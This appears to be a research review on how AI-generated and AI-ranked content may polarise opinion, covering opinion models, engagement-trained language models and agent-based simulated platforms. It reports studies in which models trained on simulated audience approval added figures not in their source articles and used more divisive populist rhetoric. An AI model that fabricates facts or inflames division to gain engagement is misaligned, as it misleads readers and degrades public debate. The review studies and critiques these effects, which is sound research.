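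Conversation can keep the two sides from moving further apart if people are tolerant enough to talk to the other side. Suppose two groups of equal size start at 0.45 and 0.55, and at each step people first move 30% of the way towards a random contact, then read a post. Talking reduces the average gap between the groups from 0.10 to 0.07, and reading restores it to 0.10. The gap stays at 0.10 as long as nobody crosses the centre. But if conversation brings everyone to the same side of 0.50, all the posts pull in the same direction and everyone drifts to that end of the scale.

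*Cultural, Structural, and Mediated Routes to Polarization in a Nonlinear Mean-Field Model* (Michaud and Jansson, 2026) finds the same two possibilities in a model of two groups with no tolerance limit. Opinions run from −1 to 1. Each group receives a message that combines the whole public's average opinion (weight 1 − τ) with the group's own opinion (weight τ). A function then multiplies small message values by a gain β and levels off near the ends of the scale.

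For opinions near the centre, the two groups' messages differ by βτ times the difference between the groups. The groups therefore move apart if βτ exceeds 1, even though both hear from the same mixture of people. An opinion that both groups share grows more extreme if β exceeds 1. Since τ is at most 1, whenever a split can grow, a shared drift can grow at least as fast. A split needs stronger tailoring to last than to start growing. At β = 2, the equations allow a balanced split once τ exceeds 0.50, but a slight imbalance destroys it unless τ is above about 0.62.

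Michaud and Jansson distinguish this from rewriting a message before anyone's feed selects it. If everybody receives the same mixture of rewritten posts, the rewriting can shift public opinion but cannot by itself divide it, as in the example of a shared slant above. An AI that exaggerates everyone's posts can widen a division only if people already hear more from their own side.

### Why a generator might prefer the extreme side

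The 2014 model's audience count gives a generator no reason to prefer extreme posts. Any post within σ of its reader's opinion adds one reader to the count, whether it matches that opinion exactly or differs by 0.05 in either direction. A small slant therefore loses no readers, and its direction depends on other things, such as the base model, the operator's instructions or a slightly stronger response to some positions. If a base model puts every post 0.02 above its reader's opinion, everyone's opinion moves up and the gaps between people stay the same.

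Clicks can favour extreme posts even when people like to read what they agree with. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, model one reader, whose opinion is on a scale from 0 to 1, and a recommender that learns which of two kinds of article gets more clicks. Every article is at 0 or 1. A reader at 0.60 clicks on articles at 1 with probability 60% and on articles at 0 with probability 40%, so the recommender mostly shows articles at 1.

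The reader's opinion combines these articles with their previous and original opinions. If the articles and the original opinion have equal weight, and the recommender shows only articles at 1, the reader settles at 0.80 and clicks 80% of the time. The reader clicks more often because the articles have made their opinion more extreme. Rossi and colleagues found that more random recommendations weaken this effect but also reduce clicks.

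An AI system that can write posts at any position is no longer limited to the two extremes, but it may still have an incentive to write extreme posts. The click formula multiplies the reader's distance from neutral by the article's. If it also applied to milder articles, a reader at 0.60 would click on an article at 0.60 only 52% of the time, and more often on a more extreme article on the same side. If clicks instead depended on how close the article was to the reader's position, a post that matched that position would get the most clicks and the reader's opinion would not change. Whether personalised posts make people more extreme therefore depends partly on whether readers respond more to posts that match their view exactly or to stronger versions of it.

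### When human producers respond to a balanced AI

An AI source can also change what its human competitors publish. In Liu and Zhu's model, as in Perego and Yuksel's, content producers divide limited space between shared information and particular tastes. Tastes lie on a circle, with producers spaced evenly around it. The AI offers a free synthesis that is correct with probability α (its reliability) and uninformative otherwise.

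The model has three phases. With four producers, and readers who care equally about shared information and their own tastes, its formulas give these values:

- Up to a reliability of 0.37, the AI has no effect on prices, content or readers' choices.
- Between 0.37 and 0.61, nobody switches to the AI, but producers lower some prices. The readers who suit a producer best benefit first. They had been paying the most, because rival producers suited them badly, and the AI gives them a better alternative.
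- Above 0.61, readers whose tastes lie between two producers start to leave. Producers had included shared information partly to keep these readers, so they now devote more space to the tastes of those who remain.

At a reliability of 0.65, the AI attracts about 26% of the readers, but the share of space for common information falls only from 55% to 53%. At the highest reliability the model allows, about 0.71, the share would fall to 50%. The effect is larger with two producers, where the share starts at 71%, and almost disappears with ten, where it starts at 51%. A social platform has far more than ten producers, so the effect would probably be weak there.

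Liu and Zhu call the change polarisation because content becomes more specialised, but the producers keep the same target tastes throughout, so none of them moves to a more extreme position. Readers' evaluations do become less alike in the third phase. This is partly because Liu and Zhu assume that the AI generates each reader's answer independently, so two readers can receive different errors. An AI that gave everyone the same answer might make their evaluations more alike.

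The model assumes a fixed number of producers, an AI that does not compete strategically, and readers who know the AI's reliability and use only one source each. It also assumes that producers can charge each reader a different price, though this may not be essential. In a rough calculation with the same formulas, where producers give their content away and only try to keep as many readers as possible, shared information falls from 67% to 59% when the AI's reliability is 0.65.

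Liu and Zhu relax two further assumptions. If the AI personalises its answers, the same three phases occur, but the AI must be more reliable to reach each one because personalised answers contain extra noise. If the AI learns from the producers' content, the producers have another reason to cut shared information, since supplying it improves a competitor. They can start cutting it before any readers leave.

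### What depends on the reward

The part of the 2014 model that describes readers applies unchanged to AI sources. Sources that send one message still draw together the people within their reach, and sources that stay far apart can still keep people apart. The part that describes sources applies only if the operator's reward or instructions lead the generator to follow a rule similar to the model's.

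| What the operator rewards or asks for | Closest rule in the models | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Posts like the most popular ones | Imitation | Sources converge |
| Many readers, who follow several sources | Choosing the best position | Sources gather where most readers are |
| Many readers, who follow one source each | Choosing the best position | With enough rivals, some sources serve minorities |
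| Difference from a popular rival | Opposing link | Disagreement can last |
| Many readers, with a separate post for each | Any post within tolerance | No change if posts mirror readers |
| Strong reactions, if extreme posts get more of them | Posts beyond each reader | The public splits or drifts to one end |

Five of these six rewards can represent the aim of an operator who wants a large audience. The sixth, the reward for differing from a popular rival, corresponds to the rule that produced lasting disagreement in the 2014 model. An operator might still choose it in the belief that differing from the rival will win over its readers, but the generator would keep moving away from the rival even if it lost readers by doing so.

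## Experiments that train language models on audience response

Two groups have trained language models on the reactions of simulated readers and then examined what the models wrote. One experiment uses readers who follow the bounded-confidence rule and tracks where the posts end up on the opinion scale. The other has readers choose between competing drafts and tracks what the winning drafts contain. Readers never change their minds in either experiment, so neither can show whether such posts polarise a public, but both give some evidence of how a source trained on audience response behaves.

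### A generator rewarded for reach

Coppolillo, Cinus and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement-Driven Content Generation with Large Language Models*, trained Gemma-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, to finish a sentence such as "Cats are the most..." in a way that would spread as widely as possible. The users were simulated. Each had a fixed opinion between 0 and 1, and a post spread among them as follows:

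1. The model's account publishes the post. A separate classifier reads the text and gives it a position between 0 (negative) and 1 (positive).
2. The account's followers see the post. A follower engages if it lies within 0.2 of their own opinion.
3. Everyone who engages exposes their own followers to the post, and those followers apply the same test.
4. The cascade stops when nobody new engages. The audience is everyone who has engaged.

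The tolerance σ is therefore 0.2, but here it determines who spreads a post and not whose opinion moves.

Because posts spread through followers, a reader can miss a post they would have liked. Suppose a network has five readers. A (opinion 0.45) and B (0.80) follow the account, C (0.30) and D (0.70) follow A, and E (0.50) follows B. A post at 0.40 reaches A and C. E would have accepted it too, but E sees only what B engages with, and B doesn't engage because the post is 0.40 away from B's opinion. A post at 0.62 reaches everyone except C, so its audience is twice as large.

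After each cascade the model received the reward

R = √(f × |A|)

where |A| is the number of users reached and f is the Flesch–Kincaid grade, an estimate of the level of schooling a text requires. Coppolillo and colleagues included f to keep the posts fluent. Since a higher grade means harder text, the formula also pays for complexity. A post at grade 16 that reaches 60 users scores 31, while a post at grade 8 that reaches 100 users scores 28. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusted the model's weights, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model's output.

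### Where the posts ended up

Opinions in the artificial networks could be mostly positive, mostly negative, centred on 0.5 or evenly spread. Communities could be sharply separated or well connected, and their members could mostly agree or mostly differ. Coppolillo and colleagues also placed the model's account in different positions, for example in the largest community, in the smallest, or at the best-connected point of the network.

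In most of these conditions, the posts moved to the sentiment that reached the most users. Training was fastest when the public was positive, because Gemma writes positively by default. When the public was mostly negative, the untrained model reached few people, and training turned its posts negative. The model usually learned faster when its account was well connected. In a few networks, it had not found the best sentiment after 80 training steps, for instance when its account was in the smallest community of a loosely clustered public with evenly spread opinions.

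The trained model did about as well as much larger untrained ones, including Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o, when opinions were positive, and much better otherwise. But the comparison favoured the trained model, because the untrained models got the same opening words and no information about the audience. In *Amplifying Your Social Media Presence*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) put such information in the prompt, as either posts that an account's followers had shared or a summary of the followers' interests. They found that prompting can raise a post's predicted spread without changing the model's weights.

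In one artificial network with evenly spread opinions, a post anywhere between 0.15 and 0.85 on the opinion scale reached the same number of users, and a post outside that range reached nobody. The reward therefore doesn't favour any position within the range, so the final position probably depends on the base model's slant.

In another network with evenly spread opinions, the account belonged to a community low on the opinion scale, and posts near that community's view reached the most people. Two generators with accounts in different communities could therefore learn to post at different positions without any information about each other. The network would separate them, much as the feed separated the creators in Schüepp and colleagues' simulation.

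### Leave and Remain

Coppolillo and colleagues also used a real network of 7,589 Twitter users who discussed Brexit before the 2016 referendum. Each user's opinion was the average stance of the tweets they had retweeted, from 0 for Remain to 1 for Leave. When the model was trained on this network, its posts drifted to the positive side. The researchers attribute this to the prominence of positive users, though Gemma's own positivity may also have contributed.

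They then isolated the two largest communities, with 3,095 users on the Leave side and 2,894 on the Remain side, and trained the model on each separately. The posts became positive in the Leave community and, more slowly, negative in the Remain community. An experiment on Italy's 2016 constitutional referendum gave similar results. The researchers also compared generated posts with real tweets by releasing both into the full network from the account that had posted the real tweet.

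| Side | Users reached by a real tweet | Users reached by a generated post |
|---|---|---|
| Leave | 2,700 | 2,799 |
| Remain | 3,739 | 2,422 |
| Italy, No | 2,233 | 2,233 |
| Italy, Yes | 435 | 412 |

The figures for the Italian No campaign are identical because the simulation uses only a post's position and starting point, so two quite different texts can reach exactly the same users. The paper also reports as a finding that a post's length made no difference to its reach, but the simulation's design made this result almost inevitable.

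These audience sizes are also predictions. Coppolillo and colleagues fitted a line relating predicted reach to actual retweets for the most engaging real tweets. On that line, a predicted reach of 2,700 users corresponds to about 230 retweets, and the real Remain tweet's lead of 1,317 users over the generated one corresponds to about 53 retweets.

Sentiment is a poor measure of stance here. The real Leave tweet calls a fact about the referendum "damning" and says democracy is broken, so a sentiment classifier could easily place it on the Remain side. The generated Leave post calls Brexit a significant turning point and invites readers on a "historical journey", but doesn't argue for leaving. The same classifier supplied the reward and measured the result, so a text it wrongly scored highly would have counted as a success.

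The two Brexit generators each serve one camp, as sources would in segmented competition, because the researchers split the network into those segments. *From Latent Influence to Language* (2026) also starts with a chosen audience, generating posts designed to spread within one group of X users who share an interest. Designs like these show that a model can learn to serve a segment, but not that it would target one without being assigned it.

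A rough calculation shows that the choice depends on whether generators compete for readers. It assumes that a post reaches everybody in its own Brexit community and nobody in the other. The first generator serves the Leave side, which has 3,095 readers. If each person reads only one generator's posts, a second generator would get about 1,548 readers by joining the first and 2,894 by serving Remain, so it serves Remain. If people read everything they accept, it would get all 3,095 readers on the Leave side, so it serves Leave too. In Coppolillo and colleagues' simulation, each post spreads independently of all others, so a second generator could not have taken readers from the first.

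### Drafts that compete for a reader's choice

In the other experiment, reported in *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write product descriptions, campaign speeches and social-media posts. For the posts, they gave the model a news article and asked for a post that would get the most likes while staying faithful to the facts. The model wrote two drafts. Twenty simulated readers, all played by GPT-4o-mini, each wrote down what they thought of both and had to choose one to like.

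The readers' characters came from a dataset of biographies. The paper's two examples are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the embittered actor from *Galaxy Quest*, so this audience is not a sample of any real population.

El and Zou used the choices in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they discarded the draft that lost the majority vote and trained the model to reproduce the winner, along with the reasoning the model had written before it. In text feedback, they did the same and also trained the model to predict the thoughts of all 20 readers, which can show which part of the winning draft readers liked as well as their overall preference. They then compared each trained model with its untrained version on about a thousand new articles.

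| Model | Win rate against untrained version | Posts with numbers not in the article | Posts encouraging unsafe acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | – | 1.66% | 1.60% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 55.4% | 3.97% | 1.69% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 4.79% | 1.86% |
| Llama, untrained | – | 7.78% | 0.98% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 52.8% | 6.64% | 1.24% |
| Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 5.53% | 1.37% |

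With text feedback, Qwen's win rate rose 7.5 points above an even split, and the number of its posts that El and Zou call disinformation nearly tripled, from about 17 in 1,024 to 49. Llama also became more popular, but its disinformation fell, so more engaging posts are not necessarily less accurate. The paper reports a 16.3% rise in unsafe encouragement for Qwen, which amounts to about three more posts in a thousand.

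The paper counts a post as "disinformation" only if GPT-4o found a number or quantitative claim in it that the article did not contain. In the paper's example, a trained model raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. This check would miss an invented quotation, and it would flag a correct figure that was not in the article.

The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Training still made posts more popular, but disinformation rose in only one of the four combinations of model and training method (Qwen with text feedback, from 2.70% to 4.79%) and fell in the other three. Unsafe encouragement also fell in three of the four.

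People judged only the product descriptions. Thirty-eight participants compared descriptions Llama wrote before and after training on text feedback, and chose the trained version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). The simulated customers had chosen it 55.9% of the time. This close match gives some reason to trust simulated customers, but a person deciding what to buy may respond to different things from a person scrolling past political posts.

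Nobody appears to have independently replicated these experiments. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports a weaker effect in a different setting, where agents had a business incentive to deceive. After 50 steps of reinforcement learning towards the business goal, the deception rate had risen by only 2 points, which was not a statistically clear change.

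### Speeches that name an enemy

The election results are more relevant to polarisation. El and Zou gave the models biographies of real congressional candidates and asked for short campaign speeches. They then counted the speeches that used charged populist language, such as "take back" or "the system is broken".

Untrained Qwen used populist language in 26.7% of speeches, and the trained versions used it in about 30%. For Llama, the share rose from 23.0% to 24.5% with rejection fine-tuning and to 25.0% with text feedback. Unlike disinformation in the social-media posts, populist language increased for both models, with both training methods and both kinds of simulated audience.

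The gains in votes were small, between 2.4 and 4.9 points. (The abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with 12.5% more populist rhetoric, but the first figure belongs to Llama with text feedback and the second to Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, whose gain was 2.4 points.)

In one example, training made a candidate's speech more divisive, though the candidate's policies could be the same in both versions. Before training, the speech describes the candidate as a "powerful defender of our Constitution". Afterwards, it describes an assault on the Constitution by "the radical progressive left". If candidates on both sides used such generators, their speeches could increase affective polarisation while every source stayed at the same point on the opinion scale. El and Zou did not measure readers' opinions, their feelings about the other side, or the distance between sources.

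### Why a majority vote favours the middle

In El and Zou's training, both drafts come from the same model, and the later contests are against a fixed, untrained version of it. No rival learns during training, although the paper's title refers to models competing for audiences.

The way they counted votes also matters. Each reader likes only one of the two drafts, so attention is exclusive. But the training keeps only the draft that the majority chose, so a vote of 11 to 9 has the same effect as a vote of 20 to 0. With 16 readers at 0.30 and four at 0.70, a draft at 0.30 beats a draft at 0.70 every time, and the model never learns to write for the four. Counting individual readers would reward writing for the four once enough rivals were sharing the other 16.

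If readers choose whichever draft is closer to their own opinion, a majority vote favours the draft closer to the median reader, as in Downs's model of elections. Repeated training would then move the generator towards the median, whichever side it started on. El and Zou's design therefore discourages the sources from moving apart, at least to the extent that position affects readers' choices. If the posts became more alike in position, that would be little evidence of how several generators would behave if each were rewarded for every reader it won.

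### Rewards taken from real engagement

El and Zou's training rewards whatever GPT-4o-mini chooses when it plays a character. Törnberg (2026), in *The Politics Attention Makes*, used real engagement instead. Törnberg trained models for each platform to predict a post's likes and shares from its text, after adjusting for follower numbers and time of posting. The data included posts on all subjects, with about 813,000 from X, 500,000 from Bluesky and 950,000 from Mastodon.

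The traits that went with more engagement depended on the platform and the kind of engagement. On all three platforms, personal stories and warmth went with more likes. Among X posts without links, insults, attacks on people's identity and toxic language went with more shares, while respect and nuance went with fewer. On Mastodon, reasoning and nuance went with more shares. Training a generator to maximise likes on X could therefore produce friendly posts, while training it to maximise shares could produce hostile ones.

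These associations were modest, and the 1% of X posts with the highest predicted engagement were less toxic than the typical post.

Törnberg then had GPT-5-mini rewrite nine neutral statements in eight styles, including angry, populist, personal and informational, and used each platform's model to select the version with the highest predicted engagement. Predicted reward rose by about 0.09 to 0.10 when the rewrites had to stay close to the original, and by 0.40 to 0.59 when the limits were looser. For Mastodon, a neutral sentence about parliament reviewing a housing plan became a post that called the situation "infuriating" and the choice a moral one.

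That selection changed how the statements sounded, and Törnberg did not place them on an opinion scale. The hostile versions also existed only because the prompt asked for them. Still, the result suggests that a generator actually rewarded for engagement could gain a good deal of it by changing its tone before it needed to change its position.

### Several generators competing for one ranking

The closest work on several trained generators comes from research on search engines. *RLRF* (Mordo, Dekel and colleagues, 2025) reports contests in which language models rewrote short documents for 30 rounds, each competing to rank first for the same search query. After every round, the models received recent documents and their ranks.

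The researchers trained some models on pairs of high-ranked and low-ranked documents. In one version, a single model wrote all the documents without competing. In the other, five copies of the model wrote them in contests, so the documents reflected how rivals respond to one another. Against four untrained rivals built on different models, a Mistral model won 29% of rounds after the first kind of training and 60% after the second, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The model evidently learned something from training on contests that it did not learn from the ranking system's feedback alone, which is a reason to doubt that experiments with one generator can predict what several would do.

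The documents in these contests converged. The trained model had a clear advantage in the first round, but by the thirtieth its rivals had moved towards similar, highly relevant documents and closed much of the gap. When Mordo and colleagues entered several trained models in the same contest, the documents became more alike.

*A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) describes "mimicking the winner" as a well-documented habit of less successful publishers in contests among people, among language models, and between people and language models. This habit resembles the imitation rule, but nobody programmed it. *CSP* (2025), which presents a simulator for such contests, traces the observation of this mimicry to early experiments with students.

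However, a search ranking gives every competitor the same target. All the documents answer one query, one formula scores them, and only first place counts as a win. The equivalent in an opinion model is a public in which everyone holds the same view, where sources converge even when attention is exclusive. The contests show that trained generators can copy one another when there is one best position. They do not show what happens when a crowded position and an empty one both have readers.

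### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to combine several trained generators, exclusive attention and readers whose opinions move. In *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), two persuaders compete in a network of AI agents whose stances can change. But the persuaders advocate opposing positions from the start, so the experiment cannot show whether seeking an audience would have made their positions diverge.

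An experiment with all three could run in repeated rounds:

1. Each generator writes several drafts on the same topic, and different groups of readers see different drafts beside the rivals' posts.
2. Every reader follows the closest post within their tolerance, and no other.
3. Each generator's training rewards a draft for every reader it wins.
4. Readers move part of the way towards what they read, then talk to one another, and the next round begins with their new opinions.

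The first version should use simulated readers whose tolerance and response to posts are known, so that definite predictions can be derived from theory and any departure from them comes from the generators. A parallel version would let readers follow every post they accept, to test whether the outcome depends on exclusive attention.

| Public | Generators | One post per reader | Every acceptable post |
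|---|---|---|---|
| 80% at 0.30 and 20% at 0.70, tolerance 0.15 | Ten | Eight serve the majority and two the minority; opinions stay put | All ten serve the majority; opinions stay put |
| Evenly spread, tolerance 0.3 | Two, starting at 0.50 | Generators move to 0.30 and 0.70; two camps form | Generators have no reason to move; most people gather near 0.50 |

The run with a divided public tests only whether the generators separate, because the two groups could not influence each other even without them. If two lasting camps formed in the evenly spread public, the generators would have caused them, since conversation alone would usually produce one large cluster. These camps should form only if reading posts shifts people's opinions faster than conversation draws them together. A further run with opinions held fixed would show how the generators behave when their posts cannot change their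 future audience.

The audience has to be much larger than El and Zou's. In the evenly spread public, a generator that moves from 0.50 to 0.40 gains 5% of the public. Among 20 readers, that is one extra reader, which could easily be lost in chance variation. With 1,000 readers the gain is 50, more than three times the typical chance variation of about 14.

The researchers would also need to measure stance separately from the reward, preferably with people checking a sample of posts. Otherwise a generator could appear to change its stance by exploiting a classifier's mistakes. They should also record the number of clusters in readers' opinions, the spread of those opinions and their average. A slant shared by all the generators could shift the average.

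If, contrary to the predictions, the generators moved apart even when readers followed everything, training would have produced something like an opposing link that nobody had specified. If they stayed together when attention was exclusive, which would also contradict the predictions, the likely reasons would be that style mattered more than position, or that the base models shared a slant that training did not overcome.

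Computing power is not much of an obstacle. A training run by El and Zou took one to two hours on a single graphics processor. Retraining ten generators 20 times each would take 200 to 400 processor-hours, or less if each round used fewer examples.

Later versions could simulate readers with language models instead of a formula. They could use the procedure in *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks* (2026), where an AI agent writes a post based on its current opinion and the followers who receive it update theirs. In *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026), the prompt allows a reader to be persuaded, to become more convinced by a post they agree with, or to hold their view more strongly after a provocative one. With the last response, hostile posts could divide readers even if the generators' positions never changed.

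Human readers would be the most informative to study but also the slowest, because their opinions would have to be measured over weeks. El and Zou point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications, so training a generator on their choices might reward invented numbers less.

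## Simulated platforms populated by AI agents

On some simulated platforms, language models run every account, so the same agents write and read the posts. The software gives each agent a short description, called a persona, and usually a starting opinion. It then shows the agent some posts and prompts it to write a new post and update its opinion. Researchers can observe whether the agents copy popular members or split into camps. Unlike the language models trained on engagement, these agents earn no reward for a large audience. The simulations therefore test how models respond to popular posts and to each other, but not what they would do to become popular.

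### A feed ranked by likes

Sources in the 2014 model copy the most popular outlet because the modellers wrote that rule into it. Usman and Williamson (2026), in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, tested whether agents drift towards popular posts just from seeing them. They fixed their analysis in advance and ran 448 trials with seven open-weight models, four small ones and three larger versions.

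Each trial had 12 agents and lasted six rounds. Half the agents started on each side of a question about platform policy, such as whether to label AI-written content. In every round, each agent wrote a post of up to 180 characters, stated its opinion and voted on up to five posts by others. In one condition, agents saw five posts from the previous round, ranked by likes. In the control condition, they saw only the topic.

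The feed made the final posts slightly more alike in wording. Usman and Williamson measured this with cosine similarity, which is 0 for two posts that share no words and 1 for two posts that use the same words equally often. Similarity rose by 0.008 for the small models and 0.011 for the larger ones.

Similarity in wording is an unreliable measure of agreement. "Labels on AI posts protect readers" and "Labels on AI posts mislead readers" disagree, but they share five of their six words, so their similarity score is 0.83 if every word counts equally. "Disclosure stops people being fooled" agrees with the first sentence but shares no words with it, so it scores 0.

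The agents' stated opinions are a better guide. Usman and Williamson looked at the six agents that started on one side of each debate and measured the share that stayed there. Among the small models, the feed lowered this share by 3.9 percentage points, or 15 agents out of 384. Twelve of these came from a single model, Qwen 3.5 4B. Among the larger models, the drop was 1.0 point, or three agents out of 288, which could easily be chance. The loss of dissenting views therefore did not replicate.

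Even the effect on wording may not be due to popularity. Agents in the control condition saw no posts, so the comparison combines the effect of reading other agents' posts with the effect of ranking them. Five posts picked at random might have spread the same phrases. Usman and Williamson suggest adding an unranked feed to separate the two effects.

### Agreement without persuasion

Older simulations found much stronger convergence. In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), ten GPT-3.5 agents discussed claims with known answers, such as whether global warming is a conspiracy. Their opinions started evenly spread on a scale from −2 to 2, with a standard deviation of 1.49. After 100 exchanges, the standard deviation had fallen to 0.60 for false versions of the claims and 0.66 for true versions, and the average opinion had moved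 towards the accurate answer.

The agents stayed further apart when their prompt included the instruction "You will only believe information that supports your beliefs", with final standard deviations of 1.24 and 1.52. This instruction resembles a low tolerance in a bounded-confidence model, and it had the effect that such a model would predict. Most of the initial disagreement remained, and almost none was added.

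Newer models differ widely from one another. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, ran the same discussion of electric-car subsidies with six models. In each of 20 rounds, ten agents, all played by the same model, read everyone's statements and then answered the same six survey questions. They measured the scaled standard deviation of the agents' opinions, which is 1 when half the agents are at each extreme and was 0.47 at the start.

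| Model | Spread after 20 rounds of discussion | Spread after 20 rounds without discussion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

Opinions moved closer together in all six populations, but newer models did not always produce more agreement. The Claude Sonnet 5 population kept more than four times as much spread in opinion as the Claude Sonnet 4.5 population.

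The last column shows results for agents that answered the survey repeatedly without reading or writing any statements. Claude Opus 5 agents converged as much without discussion as with it, so persuasion isn't needed to explain their apparent consensus. GPT-4.1 agents drifted apart when left alone, and discussion kept them together. Claude Sonnet 5 agents' opinions stayed further apart with discussion than without it.

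In another version, agents chose whom to listen to after reading everyone's statements. GPT-4.1 agents mostly chose peers who agreed with them, without being told to, and their final spread rose from 0.34 to 0.44. Claude Sonnet 5 showed the same preference more weakly, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 showed almost none. Something like a tolerance can therefore emerge by itself in some models. It preserved existing camps but didn't create new ones. When all the agents started neutral, every population stayed close to agreement.

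A built-in opinion could explain how agents converge without persuading each other. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) simulated networks of 30 agents discussing climate change, vaccines and gun control, and fitted several opinion models to the results. Adding a pull towards one fixed opinion shared by all the agents cut the error in predicting the average opinion by up to 88%. Giving extra weight to like-minded neighbours changed the error by a few percent at most.

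For Llama 3.1 agents discussing gun control, the fitted rule is

next opinion = 0.669 × current opinion + 0.004 × neighbours' average + 0.038 × initial opinion + 0.289 × 0.85

where 0.85 is the built-in opinion on a scale from −1 to 1. Under this rule, an agent that starts at −1 ends near 0.64 and one that starts at 1 ends near 0.87. The gap shrinks from 2 to 0.23, and an observer could easily mistake this for imitation, even though the neighbours have almost no weight. Neighbours mattered more in other cases, with a weight of 0.165 for Gemma 3 on the same topic. Part of the pull may also come from the measurement, because Probine and colleagues inferred opinions from the similarity of posts to reference texts.

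If AI sources on a real platform behaved like this, those built on the same model could end up posting the same message without tracking each other's audiences, even if few readers liked it.

AI agents whose opinions are otherwise stable can change them when told what other agents think. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026), 100 agents debated whether a ship remains the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. Half started in strong agreement and half in strong disagreement. Gemma 3 agents kept this split almost exactly, whether the network mixed the two sides or separated them. When the prompt included the distribution of opinions among an agent's contacts, the mixed networks moved towards agreement, while the fully separated network stayed split.

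However, the agents sometimes moved towards the minority opinion. When only 10% of Llama 3.2 agents started in agreement and agents could see their contacts' opinions, the whole population moved towards agreement in every network except the fully separated one. This happened even in networks where most agents' contacts presumably disagreed. Seeing contacts' opinions seems to have helped the model's own leaning spread.

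### What a recommender adds

*Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations* is the most direct test of a feed's effect on agents' opinions. It simulated 100 agents for 200 steps, ten times per condition. At each step, one agent wrote a post, its contacts read it, and each reader chose an updated stance from 11 levels between −1 and 1. The recommender either added permanent connections before the run or showed each post to four extra readers. It picked either agents who shared contacts or agents who were close in both the network and their opinions.

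The study defines polarisation as the variance of opinions, which would be 1 if half the agents were at each extreme. Polarisation ended at 0.64 without a recommender, and the four kinds of recommendation raised it by 0.05 to 0.12. These increases are statistically significant, but a recommender also makes agents read more posts. When the researchers stopped each run at the same total number of readings, the increases shrank to between 0.04 and 0.08.

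Most of the polarisation arose without any recommender. The starting variance was near 0.15, by a rough calculation from the rule for assigning initial opinions, so ordinary posting between contacts raised it by about 0.5. The recommender accounts for perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the total rise.

Plain averaging of opinions could not produce such a rise, but these agents often moved away from the views they read. After reading a post from the opposite side, they shifted further towards their own side in 27% to 40% of cases, depending on the model. Some also became more extreme after reading a milder post from their own side. The researchers' prompt explicitly allows readers to harden their views after a provocative post, which may have encouraged part of this repulsion.

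The agents also responded less to distant opinions, roughly as in a smooth version of bounded confidence. Readers were most likely to change their opinion when the writer's opinion was 0.4 to 0.6 from their own, or 0.2 to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. At the maximum distance, they changed it in only 8% to 24% of cases. This fits poorly with Probine and colleagues' finding that closeness hardly matters. However, the two studies used different models and prompts, and only the recommender study described each reader's stubbornness in the prompt.

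Tone also mattered. Adding a sentence that dismissed anyone who disagreed cut the average shift towards the writer from 0.23 to 0.06, even though the post's stance stayed the same.

Other simulations distinguish the spread of opinions from the division of the network. In Jiang, Teng and colleagues' *Agent-based Modeling* (2026), every agent reconnected each round to the five others whose stated opinions were closest to its own original view. Echo chambers formed whether language models or numerical rules controlled the agents, so the reconnection rule produced them. But opinions were less polarised in the language-model populations, largely because agents gave up their original positions.

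In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran 991 simulations of 100 agents, with a feed that favoured popular, recent and like-minded posts. Agents in populations with varied personalities held a wider spread of opinions but were less segregated into camps than agents in uniform populations, who rarely engaged with those they disagreed with. A study that measured only the spread of opinions could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one that measured only segregation.

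In *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks*, a few manipulators noticeably increased polarisation. Countermeasures reduced this effect but generally did not return polarisation to its original level. Usman and Williamson found no reliable advantage from spreading a message over four accounts instead of one when agents saw it equally often. An operator with many AI accounts may therefore gain mainly through extra exposure.

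### How much comes from the persona

The main objection to all these simulations is that researchers may write the polarisation into the agents' descriptions. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, tested this on a simulated version of Twitter with 500 agents. They built the personas from answers to a large US election survey, so a typical persona included the agent's age, job, interests and ideology, along with explicitly partisan statements. They then removed these statements in three stages while keeping the platform the same:

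1. Lists of the politicians and groups the agent loves or hates.
2. The statement of party identity, such as "You are a strong Democrat".
3. The agent's vote in 2020.

Even after the third stage, an agent might still be "slightly liberal" and worried about health care.

With full personas, almost no agent followed anyone from the other party, even though the feed in the main runs deliberately promoted posts from the other party. Removing the love and hate lists changed the network little, but removing party identity as well greatly increased ties across party lines. For Republican agents, the share of such ties approached the 21.5% that an earlier study found among US state legislators on Twitter. Democratic agents came close to that figure only after the statement about their vote was removed too.

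Deleting the same statements only from the agents' public profiles had little effect. The division came from each agent's private instructions and hardly at all from what agents could see about each other.

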